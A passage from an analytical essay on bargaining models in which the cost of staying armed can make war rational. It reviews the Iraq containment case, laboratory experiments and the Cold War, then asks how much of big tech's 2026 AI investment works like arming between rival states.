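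The U appears only under some conditions. In the version of the model where the costs of war are fixed, perfectly patient states put everything they have into a war whatever the balance, because the benefits of victory last forever. As attack gets stronger, their welfare falls while peace holds and then stays flat. Welfare rises again only if the states care somewhat about the present. If war is so destructive that even a certain victory is worth less than peace, neither state attacks, however strong attack is. Bressler and colleagues give nuclear weapons as a possible example, provided that both sides could retaliate after a surprise attack.

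They illustrate the rising side with Japan's Warring States period, from about 1467 to 1600. For over a century, warlords struggled to conquer and hold large territories, and the fighting went on. Three successive leaders then used new weapons and better military organisation to unite the country, and more than 250 years of peace and prosperity followed. The case fits the argument but does not test it, since better organisation may have helped Japan in ways unrelated to attack and defence. The model also has only two states, so the winner never has to arm against a third.

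Bressler and colleagues themselves urge caution. The states are best off when defence is strong, and would do better to unite by agreement than by conquest. Leaders have also often overestimated the power of attack. Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia in 1914 and Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 expecting quick victories, but both wars were long. So a government that believes it is on the rising side of the U may be at the bottom.

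### Arms bought on credit

Governments often borrow to pay for arms, and *Borrowed Power* (Slantchev 2012) shows how the debt can cause war. Money already spent on arms gives a state no reason to fight, because war cannot recover it. Debt can give it one, because in the model each side repays after a victory or a peaceful settlement but repudiates its debt after a defeat.

Suppose the stake is worth 1, a war destroys 0.2 of it, and each side has an even chance of winning and has borrowed 0.25. The winner gets 0.8 and repays 0.25, which leaves 0.55. The loser gets nothing and repays nothing. Each side expects 0.275 from war. A side that settles must repay its 0.25, so it will refuse any share below 0.525. These minimum shares add up to 1.05, which is more than the stake, so no settlement satisfies both sides. If each had borrowed only 0.15, the minimum shares would add up to 0.95 and the sides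 would settle.

In general, war follows when

*p*₂ × *D*₁ + *p*₁ × *D*₂ > cost of war,

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the debts of the two sides and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their chances of winning. Each debt counts in proportion to the chance that its owner will lose and avoid repaying it. A debt is therefore most dangerous in the hands of the weaker side. If a state with a 20 per cent chance of winning owes 0.3 and its rival owes nothing, the left side is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the two fight. If the stronger state owes the 0.3, the left side is only 0.06.

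Slantchev thinks this logic may explain the length of wars better than their outbreak. A government that is losing but can still borrow may need peace terms that its opponent will not grant. During the First World War, Germany's financial secretary planned to cover the country's war debts with a huge indemnity from its defeated enemies, as in the Franco-Prussian War. Lenders also understood the risk. The Bolsheviks repudiated £3.4 billion of Russian debt when they took power and left the war. These cases support the assumption that repayment depends on victory, but they do not show that debt by itself prevented a settlement. The basic model also leaves out the interest that lenders charge to cover the risk of defeat, which Slantchev adds in an extension.

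Slantchev denies that a commitment problem drives this kind of war, because the debts leave no deal for either side to break. Fearon calls the war at the start of his 2011 model a commitment problem, since both states would be better off if they could bind themselves not to arm. Slantchev's borrowers would also gain from a binding promise not to borrow, so he and Fearon disagree mainly about which step to call the cause. Coe's distinction between the origin of the waste and the reason for fighting applies to both models.

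### Where the models disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about whether armed peace can last. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models two countries that choose their arms at the same time, observe each other and then decide whether to attack. When war costs very little, they attack even if they are evenly matched, to avoid paying for arms in the future. When war is ruinous, they stay at peace. Between these extremes, lasting peace is impossible except in special cases. If the countries matched each other's arms and never fought, one could save money by arming slightly less, and its rival would still not find a war worthwhile. Because no fixed level of arms is stable, the countries vary their spending unpredictably. War eventually breaks out when one is heavily armed and the other lightly armed, though the peace before it can be long.

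Jackson and Morelli attribute the difference between their result and Powell's to timing. In his model, a state that cuts its arms must wait while its rival responds, so it cannot safely save money this way. They read his model as one of perpetual peace, but Fearon says that war may be its only equilibrium when deterrence needs too many arms. Powell himself claimed only to have found sufficient conditions for peace, so war could still occur when they do not hold. States might also avoid cutting their arms because, in Fearon's 2018 model, a state with fewer arms would do worse in its other disputes. Bressler and colleagues rely on this to rule out the unpredictable spending that Jackson and Morelli found.

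The models also differ on whether war becomes more likely when arms have a stronger effect on the odds of winning. In Fearon's 2011 draft, a stronger effect makes war at the outset more likely, because the states must build more before a small lead stops tempting them to attack. Jackson and Morelli find that a stronger effect makes war less frequent, because countries more often choose arms that offset each other, though they may spend more and end up no better off. The two results concern different causes of war. Fearon's evenly matched states fight to avoid the cost of a race, while Jackson and Morelli's countries usually fight because one has armed more than the other.

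The models also differ on the effect of patience. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, where keeping the peace means arming again later, patience makes war more attractive. In Fearon's 2011 draft, it can make war more or less attractive. Patient states must build more arms before they reach a stable level, but they also put more value on the peace that follows, when they no longer have to build. The effect of patience therefore depends largely on whether the rivals can eventually stop building arms.

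The table lists what each factor does to the arming burden and to the appeal of war.

| Factor | Arming burden | Appeal of war | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patience, arms bought anew each period | Not the main effect | Rises | Garfinkel and Syropoulos |
| More patience, arms that last | Rises during the build-up | Can rise or fall | Fearon, 2011 |
| Attack gains on defence | Rises in peace; falls in war once attack has the advantage | Rises | Bressler and colleagues |
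| Arms have more effect on who wins | Rises | Rises | Fearon, 2011 |
| Arms have more effect on who wins | May rise | War becomes less frequent | Jackson and Morelli |
| Wars end sooner and more decisively | Not the main effect | Rises, because war destroys less | Bressler and colleagues |
| Arms last and need no upkeep | Ends once the states reach a stable level | High only before a long build-up | Fearon, 2011 |
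| Arms last but need upkeep | Never ends, and the stable level rises | Rises | Fearon, 2011 |
| Arms bought with debt | Continues as repayments | Rises, most of all if the weaker side owes the money | Slantchev, 2012 |

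## Has the cost of an armed peace ever led to war?

Rational rivals could fight to stop paying for arms, but that does not mean any have. The most detailed attempt to find a real case is Coe's account of the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. He built a model for this one war and argued that the United States attacked because keeping Iraq weak had become more expensive than overthrowing its government.

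A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 but left its ruler, Saddam Hussein, in power. For the next twelve years the United States and its allies followed a policy of containment. Sanctions limited Iraq's trade and oil sales. American forces stayed at nearby bases, and their aircraft enforced no-fly zones over the north and south of the country to protect the Kurds and Shia there. International inspectors searched for weapons programmes, and occasional air strikes pressed Iraq to admit them. Containment was a form of arming, since it improved American prospects in a war, but it also aimed to stop Iraq from arming.

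### A model of one war

Coe models the United States and Iraq as two players, each a single decision-maker. In every period they divide a stake that includes influence in the region, oil and the treatment of Iraq's people. The United States first decides whether to pay for containment. It then either attacks or offers Iraq a division, and if Iraq rejects the offer, they fight. If Iraq accepts, it also decides whether to work on nuclear weapons. Chance determines whether that work succeeds and whether the United States detects it. A war ends the game with complete victory for one side. Both players know all the odds and costs.

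Coe's model is written in symbols, so the table below uses invented numbers that satisfy all his assumptions. The stake is worth 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.95, so holding the whole stake forever, starting now, is worth 20. Like his model, the table spreads the cost of a war evenly over all later years.

| | No containment | Containment | Iraq has nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chance of winning a war | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
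| Cost of war to the United States, per year | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Cost of war to Iraq, per year | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| What Iraq expects from war, per year | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Iraq's yearly chance of getting nuclear weapons if it tries | 0.20 | 0.01 | |

Containment costs the United States 0.03 a year and Iraq 0.02. Without containment, the United States has only a 10 per cent chance each year of detecting Iraq's work.

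Coe needs four assumptions to get a clear prediction. One is that Iraq would rather wait for nuclear weapons than fight, even if the United States offered it nothing in the meantime. In the example, fighting at once is worth 1 to Iraq in total. Waiting is worth about 3.2, because Iraq could demand 0.20 a year once it had nuclear weapons. Coe thinks this assumption surely held, since Iraq was far weaker than the United States and had been very close to building a weapon before the 1991 war.

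The argument also assumes that the United States prefers war to leaving Iraq alone, even if it would have to concede nothing until Iraq had the weapons. In the example, war is worth about 18.6 to the United States and tolerating the weapons programme about 16.8. This assumption is the easiest to dispute. The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt argued before the invasion that the United States could deter a nuclear-armed Iraq, and Coe grants that many more people agreed once they had seen what the war cost. His evidence for the assumption is that the United States had earlier at least risked war to stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

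The model also assumes that Iraq would cheat on any deal the United States was willing to offer. Because the United States can expect 18.57 from war, it would concede at most 1.43 of the 20. If Iraq took the deal and kept working in secret, each year it would have a 20 per cent chance of gaining another 2.57 and an 8 per cent chance of being caught and attacked, which would leave it 1.05 worse off, so cheating is clearly worthwhile. Coe points out that Iraq had almost built a weapon before 1991 without foreign intelligence agencies noticing. Even under containment, inspectors learned of major parts of Iraq's weapons programmes only when the programmes' director, a member of Saddam's family, defected after a quarrel.

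The last assumption is that containment works. In the example, the hope of getting nuclear weapons under containment is worth about 0.3 to Iraq. That is less than the 0.4 it could expect from war, so the United States need only offer it 0.4. In 2002, after four years without inspections, American intelligence still thought that Iraq was five to seven years from a weapon.

If all four assumptions hold, Iraq expects the same payoff whether the United States contains it or attacks it. The United States keeps whatever is left over, so under Coe's Proposition 2.1 it attacks if containment wastes more than war, and otherwise contains Iraq while Iraq keeps trying for nuclear weapons. The waste includes Iraq's losses as well as America's, because the more containment hurts Iraq, the more the United States must concede to keep it from fighting.

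In the example, war costs the two sides a total of 1. Containment costs them 0.05 a year, or about 0.79 in total after the current year, so the United States contains Iraq. If the American share of containment's cost rose by 0.02 a year, the total would be about 1.11 and the United States would attack, even though Iraq would be no stronger and neither side would have learned anything new.

Both outcomes waste value, and Coe gives three conditions that together make this unavoidable. Iraq could not promise not to exploit nuclear weapons once it had them, it could not promise not to seek them, and the United States could not monitor Iraq perfectly at no cost. If Iraq could make either promise, the United States would have no reason to contain it. If the United States could see everything at no cost and respond at once, Iraq would gain nothing by starting secret work. Containment made all three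 problems manageable, but it was costly. The United States kept it up for twelve years because Iraq might otherwise become stronger, and on Coe's account it stopped because the cost rose.

### Had containment become dearer than war?

Coe lists military, economic, humanitarian, diplomatic, political and security costs of containment, and judges that all of them rose between 1991 and 2003. Iraq used oil contracts to win over France, Russia and China, which became less willing to enforce the sanctions. Many of Iraq's neighbours traded with it illegally. The sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and much of the world blamed the United States. George W. Bush's administration tried to replace them with narrower "smart sanctions", but two attempts failed in the United Nations Security Council. Coe argues that the United States could still have contained Iraq on its own, but that it would have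 had to compensate Iraq's neighbours for their lost trade and accept worse relations with its allies.

He thinks the expected military, economic, humanitarian and security costs of war fell over the same years. Containment itself contributed, because the sanctions had weakened Iraq's army and left less of its economy for a war to destroy. American forces had also gained precision bombing and better coordination. The United States had expected Iraqi officers to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had supported opposition groups, but by 1996 he had broken those groups or driven them out of the country. After that, nobody could expect the yearly cost of containment to end soon without a war.

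Although the cost of containment was rising and the expected cost of war was falling, containment may still have been cheaper than war, so Coe turned to two studies that estimated these costs from what was known before the invasion. In 2002, the economist William Nordhaus estimated the cost of war. Davis, Murphy and Topel (2006), in *War in Iraq versus Containment*, estimated the costs of both war and containment as they would have appeared in early 2003.

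| Option | Estimate by | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Nordhaus | $100 billion | $2 trillion |
| War | Davis and colleagues | $100 billion | $870 billion |
| Containment | Davis and colleagues | $300 billion | $700 billion |

These ranges overlap too much to show which option was cheaper. With the figures from Davis and colleagues, war could have cost from $600 billion less than containment to $570 billion more. With Nordhaus's high figure, it could have cost $1.7 trillion more. Alan Krueger, another economist, called such totals "little more than educated guessing by other means". The estimates leave out diplomatic and political costs, which Coe thinks may be as large as those the economists measured. They also mainly compare costs to the United States, while Coe's proposition adds up the costs to both countries. Davis and colleagues did estimate that war would leave most Iraqis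 better off economically and more likely to survive than containment would, but that estimate is similarly uncertain.

Coe answers that the true totals do not matter, because the decision depended on what American leaders believed, and the estimates range so widely that a reasonable person could have believed either containment or invasion would cost less. That is a fair explanation of why well-informed people disagreed, but it makes his theory much harder to test, since leaders who choose war usually think it better than the alternative. The study by Davis and colleagues appeared three years after the invasion, so it isn't evidence of what those leaders thought. Better evidence would be documents in which officials compared the cost of containing Iraq for another ten years with the cost of invading it.

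The timing also fits the model poorly. In 1999, Clinton administration officials saw that effective containment was becoming far more expensive and that a coup was unlikely. In the model, the United States attacks as soon as containment costs more than war, but the actual invasion came in 2003. Coe argues that American leaders did not think voters would support an unprovoked war until the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the Bush administration could link Iraq to terrorism. He considers the attacks necessary but not sufficient for the war, because many of its supporters had favoured war well before 2001. This explanation is plausible, but it drops the assumption that the United States acted as a single decision-maker.

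Coe also argues that other rationalist accounts fail to explain the war's timing. Iraq's inability to make credible promises and American uncertainty about its weapons were both present from 1991, and in the early 1990s inspectors caught Iraq hiding weapons work while international support for action was strong, so neither problem explains why the United States waited until 2003. Coe also doubts that uncertainty could have caused the war, because weapons and laboratories are physical things that inspectors can look for. When the United States massed troops in 2002, Saddam let the inspectors back in, and the administration went to war despite their findings. Coe infers that it had already decided to stop paying for containment, but leaders who had decided on war for any other reason could have acted the same way.

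Other scholars explain this war differently. Debs and Monteiro also give a strictly rationalist account, but they base it on the danger of a shift in power and on uncertainty. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, agrees that commitment problems and private information were central but finds that bargaining theory does not adequately explain the war.

Coe calls finding the main cause of any war "a black art", and he proposes three tests for attributing a war to costly peace. First, the rivals must have had some means other than war of controlling the shift in power or the lack of information. Second, peace must have been costly to the two sides taken together, not just disappointing to one of them. Third, war must have been expected to reduce those costs in a way that no agreement could. Iraq passes the first test if containment was as effective as Coe believes. The second is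 harder to pass because his list of costs includes Iraq's support for terrorism and the lost opportunity to spread liberal government in the region. These are better described as reasons the United States disliked Saddam's rule than as costs of holding him in check. If almost any motive for invading counts as a cost of peace, the theory explains the war too easily.

Iraq is therefore a plausible case, and Coe claims little more, calling his evidence "by no means conclusive". His CV still listed the paper that makes this argument as a working paper after the Journal of Politics published his article *Containing Rogues* in 2018, so he apparently did not regard the article as a replacement. He also suggests that some wars over thrones had the same cause. If two claimants divided a kingdom, each would need an army to guard its half, and if one large army is cheaper to run than several small ones,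 a war to keep the kingdom whole could cost less than dividing it. He does not test this idea.

### What people do in the laboratory

McBride and Skaperdas (2014; working paper 2009), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, report an experiment that varied how long a rivalry lasted to see whether people would fight more. Historians cannot run such a test because they cannot rerun a war with a different discount factor.

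The experimenters recruited 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, for three sessions of 24. Computers paired the students anonymously to compete for a prize of 100 points a round, later exchanged for dollars. Each student paid 30 points for arms in the first round and then chose to "split" or "flip", neutral words for settling and fighting. If both split, each received half the prize, or 20 points after paying for arms, in that round and every later one. If either flipped, they fought. The fight destroyed 30 points, and a random draw picked a winner, who gained 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round. The loser lost the 30 points paid for arms and got nothing afterwards.

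The experimenters varied the chance that the match would continue after each round, which acted as the discount factor. The cost of arms and destruction set the point at which fighting becomes worthwhile:

30 / (30 + 30 + 30) = 1/3.

The numerator is the amount a fight destroys, and the denominator is that amount plus the two students' arms costs. Each student expects more from splitting if the chance of another round is below one third, and more from flipping if it is above.

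| Chance of another round | Each expects if both split | Each expects if they fight | Choices to flip | Matches with a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

The students chose to fight far more often in matches with longer horizons than in single-round matches, and changing the order of the matches did not remove this effect. Fights outnumber choices to flip because one student could start a fight alone. Of the 72 students, 39 flipped more often at both longer horizons than in single-round matches, as the theory predicts. The students who could explain why fighting became more attractive were the most likely to do so.

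The choices did not follow the payoffs closely, though. In single-round matches, students chose to flip over a quarter of the time, although flipping lowered their expected payoff. Raising the chance of another round from 0.5 to 0.75 increased the advantage of flipping from 15 points to 75, yet the share of flips rose by only three percentage points, which could be due to chance. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students disliked risk or cared about equal payoffs.

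The experiment shows that ordinary people will fight to escape the cost of staying armed when the rules make fighting the better bet, but not that real rivals face such rules. The students could not disarm together or change their minds after the first round. A fight always eliminated the loser, and the destruction did not carry over into later rounds. Both rules make fighting more attractive, and neither might hold in a real war. A student who lost 30 points also had far less to fear than a government that might lose its country. Nor could the students choose how much to arm, although McBride and Skaperdas show that in their model such a choice leads to conflict under a wider range of conditions.

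Smith, Houser and colleagues changed two of these features in *The Costs of Conflict*. Their 108 students at George Mason University each bought up to five units of arms, saw what their partners had bought, and then decided whether to fight over a prize of 100 a round. Any destruction was permanent. In some matches a fight destroyed 10 regardless of what the students had bought, while in others it destroyed 10 for every unit the pair held. The experimenters also varied the price of a unit between 10 and 30.

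| Destruction | Price of arms | Average units bought | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Low | 3.85 | 72% |
| Fixed | High | 2.65 | 69% |
| Grows with arms | Low | 3.03 | 37.5% |
| Grows with arms | High | 1.99 | 55% |

When destruction grew with arms, students fought much less. Two students who each held three units could expect 80 from four rounds of peace under either rule. A fight was worth 150 to each of them if it destroyed 10 of the prize, but only 50 if it destroyed 60. So part of the drop in fighting came from making fights more destructive. Smith and colleagues argue that it is realistic for destruction to grow with arms, since a war with tanks and missiles destroys more than a fist fight, and that models with fixed destruction predict too much war.

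Varying the price of arms gave mixed support to the theory of costly peace. Where destruction grew with arms, tripling the price raised the share of choices to fight from 37.5 to 55 per cent, as the theory predicts. Where destruction was fixed, the price made no clear difference. The higher price may also have encouraged risk-taking, because losses were common when arms were expensive and the experimenters rounded any loss in a match up to zero. Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the rounding changed behaviour, but the result was close enough to significance that they did not rule it out.

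Two other experiments show that the effect of a longer future depends on why the rivals might fight. Tingley also found that people fought more when they were more likely to meet again, but in his experiment nobody paid for arms, and the fighting was preventive because one player expected to weaken. In another preventive-war experiment, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that repeated interaction made war less likely. A longer future therefore does not reliably lead to war in the laboratory, and McBride and Skaperdas's finding may not hold where players can build trust or punish each other.

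*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2021) reports the experiment closest to a real arms race. Players earned money over many rounds and could spend some of it on weapons. The player with more weapons could then pay to strike, which removed almost all of the victim's future earnings and any chance of striking back. Peace held better when the players were evenly armed, as Jackson and Morelli's model would suggest.

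### The Cold War

The Cold War is the most obvious objection to the theory. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for about four decades, at enormous expense, without fighting directly. A heavy arming burden therefore does not lead to war by itself. In the theory, however, the burden is weighed against the cost of war, which nuclear weapons made extraordinarily high.

As a rough calculation, suppose that the two countries spent 10 per cent of their combined output on arms each year, close to the share that the United States spent in the late 1960s. With a discount factor of 0.95, ending that spending permanently would have been worth 1.9 years of output, while a nuclear war that permanently destroyed half of their output would have cost 9.5 years of it. The expected saving was even smaller because the rivals had reason to doubt that a war would be decisive, and because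 the rivalry might have ended without one, as it eventually did.

Only a large advantage for the attacker could have reversed this. Under Powell's condition for very patient states, which counts the cost of standing on the defensive, at least one side would have preferred war if striking first, rather than being struck first, had raised its chance of winning by more than 80 percentage points. Neither side could expect an advantage close to that size once both had missiles on submarines that a surprise attack could not reliably find. The results from Smith and colleagues support the same conclusion, since the arms that made the peace expensive also made war more destructive.

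So the condition implies that the superpowers would stay at peace. But this is weak support for the theory, because the ordinary bargaining model, in which peace costs nothing, implies the same. The years from 1945 to 1949 are a harder test. Only the United States had nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate in kind, and the United States faced the prospect of a long and expensive arms race. According to Coe, the United States considered a war to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, but its leaders believed the public would not support an unprovoked attack. Such a war would have been partly preventive, so it would not have shown that the cost of arms was enough to cause war. The United States may also have thought that a war against the Soviet army in Europe would cost more than the arms race. But if Coe is right, public opinion restrained American leaders in the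 1940s as it did over Iraq in the 1990s, and governments can keep paying for an armed peace for years after some of their officials have come to prefer war.

During the Cold War, the superpowers armed and funded opposing sides in divided countries. Coe asks, but does not answer, whether some civil wars began because each superpower encouraged its clients to win control so that it could stop paying. Showing that this happened would take evidence that a superpower pushed its clients to fight because the aid had become too expensive, and not just because it wanted them to win.

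## Is spending on AI a form of arming?

In models of costly peace, rivals spend on arms that serve only to fight or deter. Most spending on AI also produces something people will pay for, so the theory applies to AI only if part of that spending works like arms. The size of that part determines how much rivals could save by fighting.

### Three tests

The models suggest three tests for any item of spending. The first is whether it improves a side's chances in a fight, because that is how arms matter in every model. The second is whether the side must keep paying to preserve that effect. In Fearon's 2011 draft, once rivals have enough weapons that last and need no upkeep, they have nothing more to pay for them, so a war would then save nothing. The third is whether the spending would stop after victory, because a decisive war saves only what the winner no longer needs to buy.

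Spending belongs in the arming burden only if it helps in a fight, has to be renewed regularly, and would not be made without the rival. Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year on surveillance satellites and would spend $6 billion on them even if its rival disappeared. The satellites help in a fight and need regular replacement, but only the $4 billion a year spent because of the rival counts. The answer also depends on which rivalry is in question. If Google builds a data centre to keep customers from moving to Microsoft, the spending is not part of the burden of arming against China, because Google would still have that reason to build it after an American victory over China.

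### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) calculated that their guidance to investors totaled between $720 billion and $740 billion by the end of October. The last column below shows their spending on property and equipment through the end of September, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

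| Company | Guidance in January | Guidance in October | Spent by September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $175.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $132 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $106 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $83.1 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | $496.7 billion |

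The $496.7 billion was 93 per cent more than in the same months of 2025 and almost equalled the $498 billion in cash the four businesses generated. Bank of America expects spending by the largest cloud companies to reach as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

Some of the $725 billion is not for AI. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) puts the AI share at about 75 per cent for a group that also includes Oracle, and at that rate about $544 billion would go to AI. These companies are American, but the arming burden includes both sides' spending, and Chinese companies are investing too. Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan, with more than $53 billion of investment, for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all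 work.

### Which AI spending passes the tests?

Most spending on AI goes to data centres and chips. A side can use the same chips to serve customers, train a military system or search for weaknesses in a rival's software, so they help it in a fight only if it uses them for military purposes.

Chips need replacing, but estimates of how soon vary. Google told investors that servers and networking equipment, which made up about 65 per cent of its technical investment in the third quarter, generally last six years. The rest went into data centres, which last seven to 40 years. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, assumes that a chip lasts three to seven years, because failures and newer models can end its working life before the largest companies finish writing it off, which takes them four to six years.

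Second-hand prices fall faster still. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that by March 2026 Nvidia's V100 chip, released in 2018, had lost 99.4 per cent of its value and sold for $60. The A100, released in 2020, had lost 84.2 per cent and sold for $1,900. These losses average about 48 and 27 per cent a year. But Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, uses its chips heavily for five or six years and then gives them lighter tasks for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Working life is the better measure of depreciation for ordinary computing, but resale price may be better for a rivalry, because a side's strength depends on how its chips compare with its rival's.

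A rough calculation suggests that rivals that stopped expanding could maintain what they bought in 2026 for much less a year than they paid for it. If Google's split held for all four companies, about $471 billion of the $725 billion would buy servers and networking equipment. At today's prices, replacing that equipment every six years would cost about $79 billion a year, and replacing it every three years would cost about $157 billion a year. A large part of today's spending looks like a build-up, which may end. After a victory, the winner would keep using data centres that earned money, so most of this spending fails the last test.

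A frontier training run uses a very large number of chips to produce a model more capable than earlier ones. The lead lasts only until a rival catches up, so keeping it clearly requires more spending. A winner might train new models less often, but would still want better ones to sell. Outsiders can seldom tell what such runs cost. Few developers of commercial models publish the chip-hours they use, so *Measured from the feed* relied on the 665,000 reported for Seaweed-7B, a video model.

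Cyber defence has to keep up with new attacks, and it can make attackers spend more. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker and a defender who each choose how much to spend on AI, with the chance of a breach depending on both amounts. The attacker's AI also makes existing defences less effective. The more the defender has spent, the more there is for the attacker to undermine, so defensive spending can raise the return on attacking. This resembles the feedback loop in Fearon's 2018 model, in which each state's arms force the other to buy more. But most organisations also defend against criminals, who would remain after one state had defeated another.

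Military AI is the kind of AI spending closest to ordinary arming. In January 2026, the American Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first", and a commentary from the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute warned that a winner-takes-all approach would bring massive financial costs. The Pentagon's public contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which Patell and Guest cite in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), had a ceiling of $200 million each. Together they come to at most $800 million, or about 0.11 per cent of the $725 billion in company spending. But these four contracts give little idea of what the United States and China spend on military AI in total.

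Military budgets may also understate the burden of arming. Patell and Guest point out that the American government could buy powerful systems from companies that remain independent, and that rivals may believe the government and these companies are closer than they are. They cite a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that surpassed human players at the board game Go. The Chinese researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government that sees a foreign company's data centres as a military threat may arm in response, even if the company built them only for customers.

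The last kind of spending protects model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Guards and monitoring keep a rival from stealing a lead, and they need constant funding. Companies would still pay for some of this after a war, to keep out competitors and thieves. Physically protecting data centres from attack, by contrast, is mostly a single large cost. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) estimates that burying them could push the total cost of one project into several hundred billion dollars. The tunnels would not increase what the chips produce. As with the arms race in Fearon's 2011 draft, the prospect of that cost could be a reason to fight, but only before anyone had paid it.

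| Spending | Helps in a fight? | Needs renewal? | Would stop after victory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips | Only if a side turns them to military use | Chips within years, buildings within decades | Mostly not |
| Frontier training runs | If the new abilities matter militarily | Yes, whenever a rival catches up | Perhaps in part |
| Cyber defence | Yes | Yes | In part, since criminals remain |
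| Military AI | Yes | Yes | Largely, unless other enemies remain |
| Security around model weights | Yes | Staff yes, tunnels rarely | In part, since thieves remain |

### How large could the burden be?

No company filing or economic study establishes what share of AI investment counts as arming. If arming accounts for 5 per cent of the $725 billion, the burden is about $36 billion a year. At 20 per cent it is $145 billion, and at 50 per cent about $363 billion. If only three quarters of the $725 billion goes to AI, the 50 per cent case means that two thirds of AI investment is arming, which would be hard to reconcile with the table above.

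These amounts matter only relative to the rivals' output. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, put spending on data centres, chips and related infrastructure at around 1 per cent of national output in the most exposed economies. The table below uses that figure as the total for two rivals and adds the share that counts as arming to the 2 per cent of output they already spent on deterring each other in the earlier example. That example used a discount factor of 0.95 and an invented war cost of 40 per cent of a year's output, and assumed a decisive war that left the winner with nothing to guard.

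| Share of AI investment that is arming | Yearly burden from the four companies | Total arming, as a share of output | Expected saving from war, in years of output | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2.00% | 0.38 | Peace |
| 5 per cent | $36 billion | 2.05% | 0.39 | Peace |
| 20 per cent | $145 billion | 2.20% | 0.42 | War |
| 50 per cent | $363 billion | 2.50% | 0.48 | War |

War becomes cheaper than peace when the share passes about 11 per cent, but only because the example began so close to the dividing line. If war cost half a year's output, peace would be cheaper in every row. Without the existing military spending, even the 50 per cent case would save less than a tenth of a year's output. At today's scale, AI spending could lead two rivals to prefer war if they were already close to doing so, but on these figures it would not be enough by itself.

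### Investment, or a race that nobody wants?

The strongest reason for counting only a low share of AI spending as arming is that customers are buying what the companies build. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, called demand for AI hot, though she also called spending on it "monstrous". Amazon's cloud business grew by 39 per cent in the year to the third quarter, to $46 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that a new data centre typically earns back its cost within a few quarters, and that its owners can move older chips to easier work. If so, the spending is investment, like building a factory, and the destruction of data centres would add to the cost of a war.

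The companies' accounts are less reassuring. In the third quarter, Google, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in, Finance.ua reports. Fast growth could explain this, since the companies pay for new data centres before they earn anything from them. Profitability also depends on how long the equipment lasts. For an AI investment to pay, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), each year's revenue must cover the investment divided by its useful life, plus running costs and the cost of capital. A $100 billion investment with running costs of $10 billion a year and an 8 per cent cost of capital needs about $35 billion of revenue a year if the equipment lasts six years, and about $51 billion if it lasts three.

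The same work calls the cloud companies' investment "partly defensive", because a company that stops investing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and so lose more money than it would by continuing to build at a loss. This is the best argument for a higher share. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, tries to measure the waste. In its model, companies compete for a few dominant positions and invest about 1.5 times as much as would be efficient, or about three times as much if demand responds less to price. A third of the investment is wasted in the first case and two thirds in the second. A third of the $544 billion of AI spending would be about $181 billion a year, or a quarter of the whole $725 billion. Fortune (2026) reported a related BIS finding that competition reduces the industry's total surplus as investment rises, and could make it negative.

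But waste in a race between companies is different from arming between states. The companies in the BIS model are competing for revenue, and would be even if China had no AI industry. Their excess spending would belong in the arming burden of the United States and China only if the American companies would spend less without Chinese competition. The companies also can't escape the waste by going to war with each other, though one might buy a rival or drive it out of business.

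Some evidence suggests that the leading developers would prefer a slower race. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", and the heads of other American AI companies soon supported him. They wanted more time for safety research, so their support does not show that they thought the race too expensive. Still, if each would slow down only when the others did, some of their spending is due to the rivalry.

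*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with a profit formula in which the same spending can be part investment and part arming. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own technology and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If, for illustration, α is 0.5 and β is 0.4, a company that advances by one unit while its rival stands still raises its own profit by 65 per cent and cuts its rival's by 33 per cent. If both advance by one unit, each gains only about 11 per cent, because the rival's advance cancels most of the gain. Spending on these advances would be pure arming if α and β were equal, since the advances would cancel completely, and ordinary investment if β were zero.

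### Models of the AI race rarely include war

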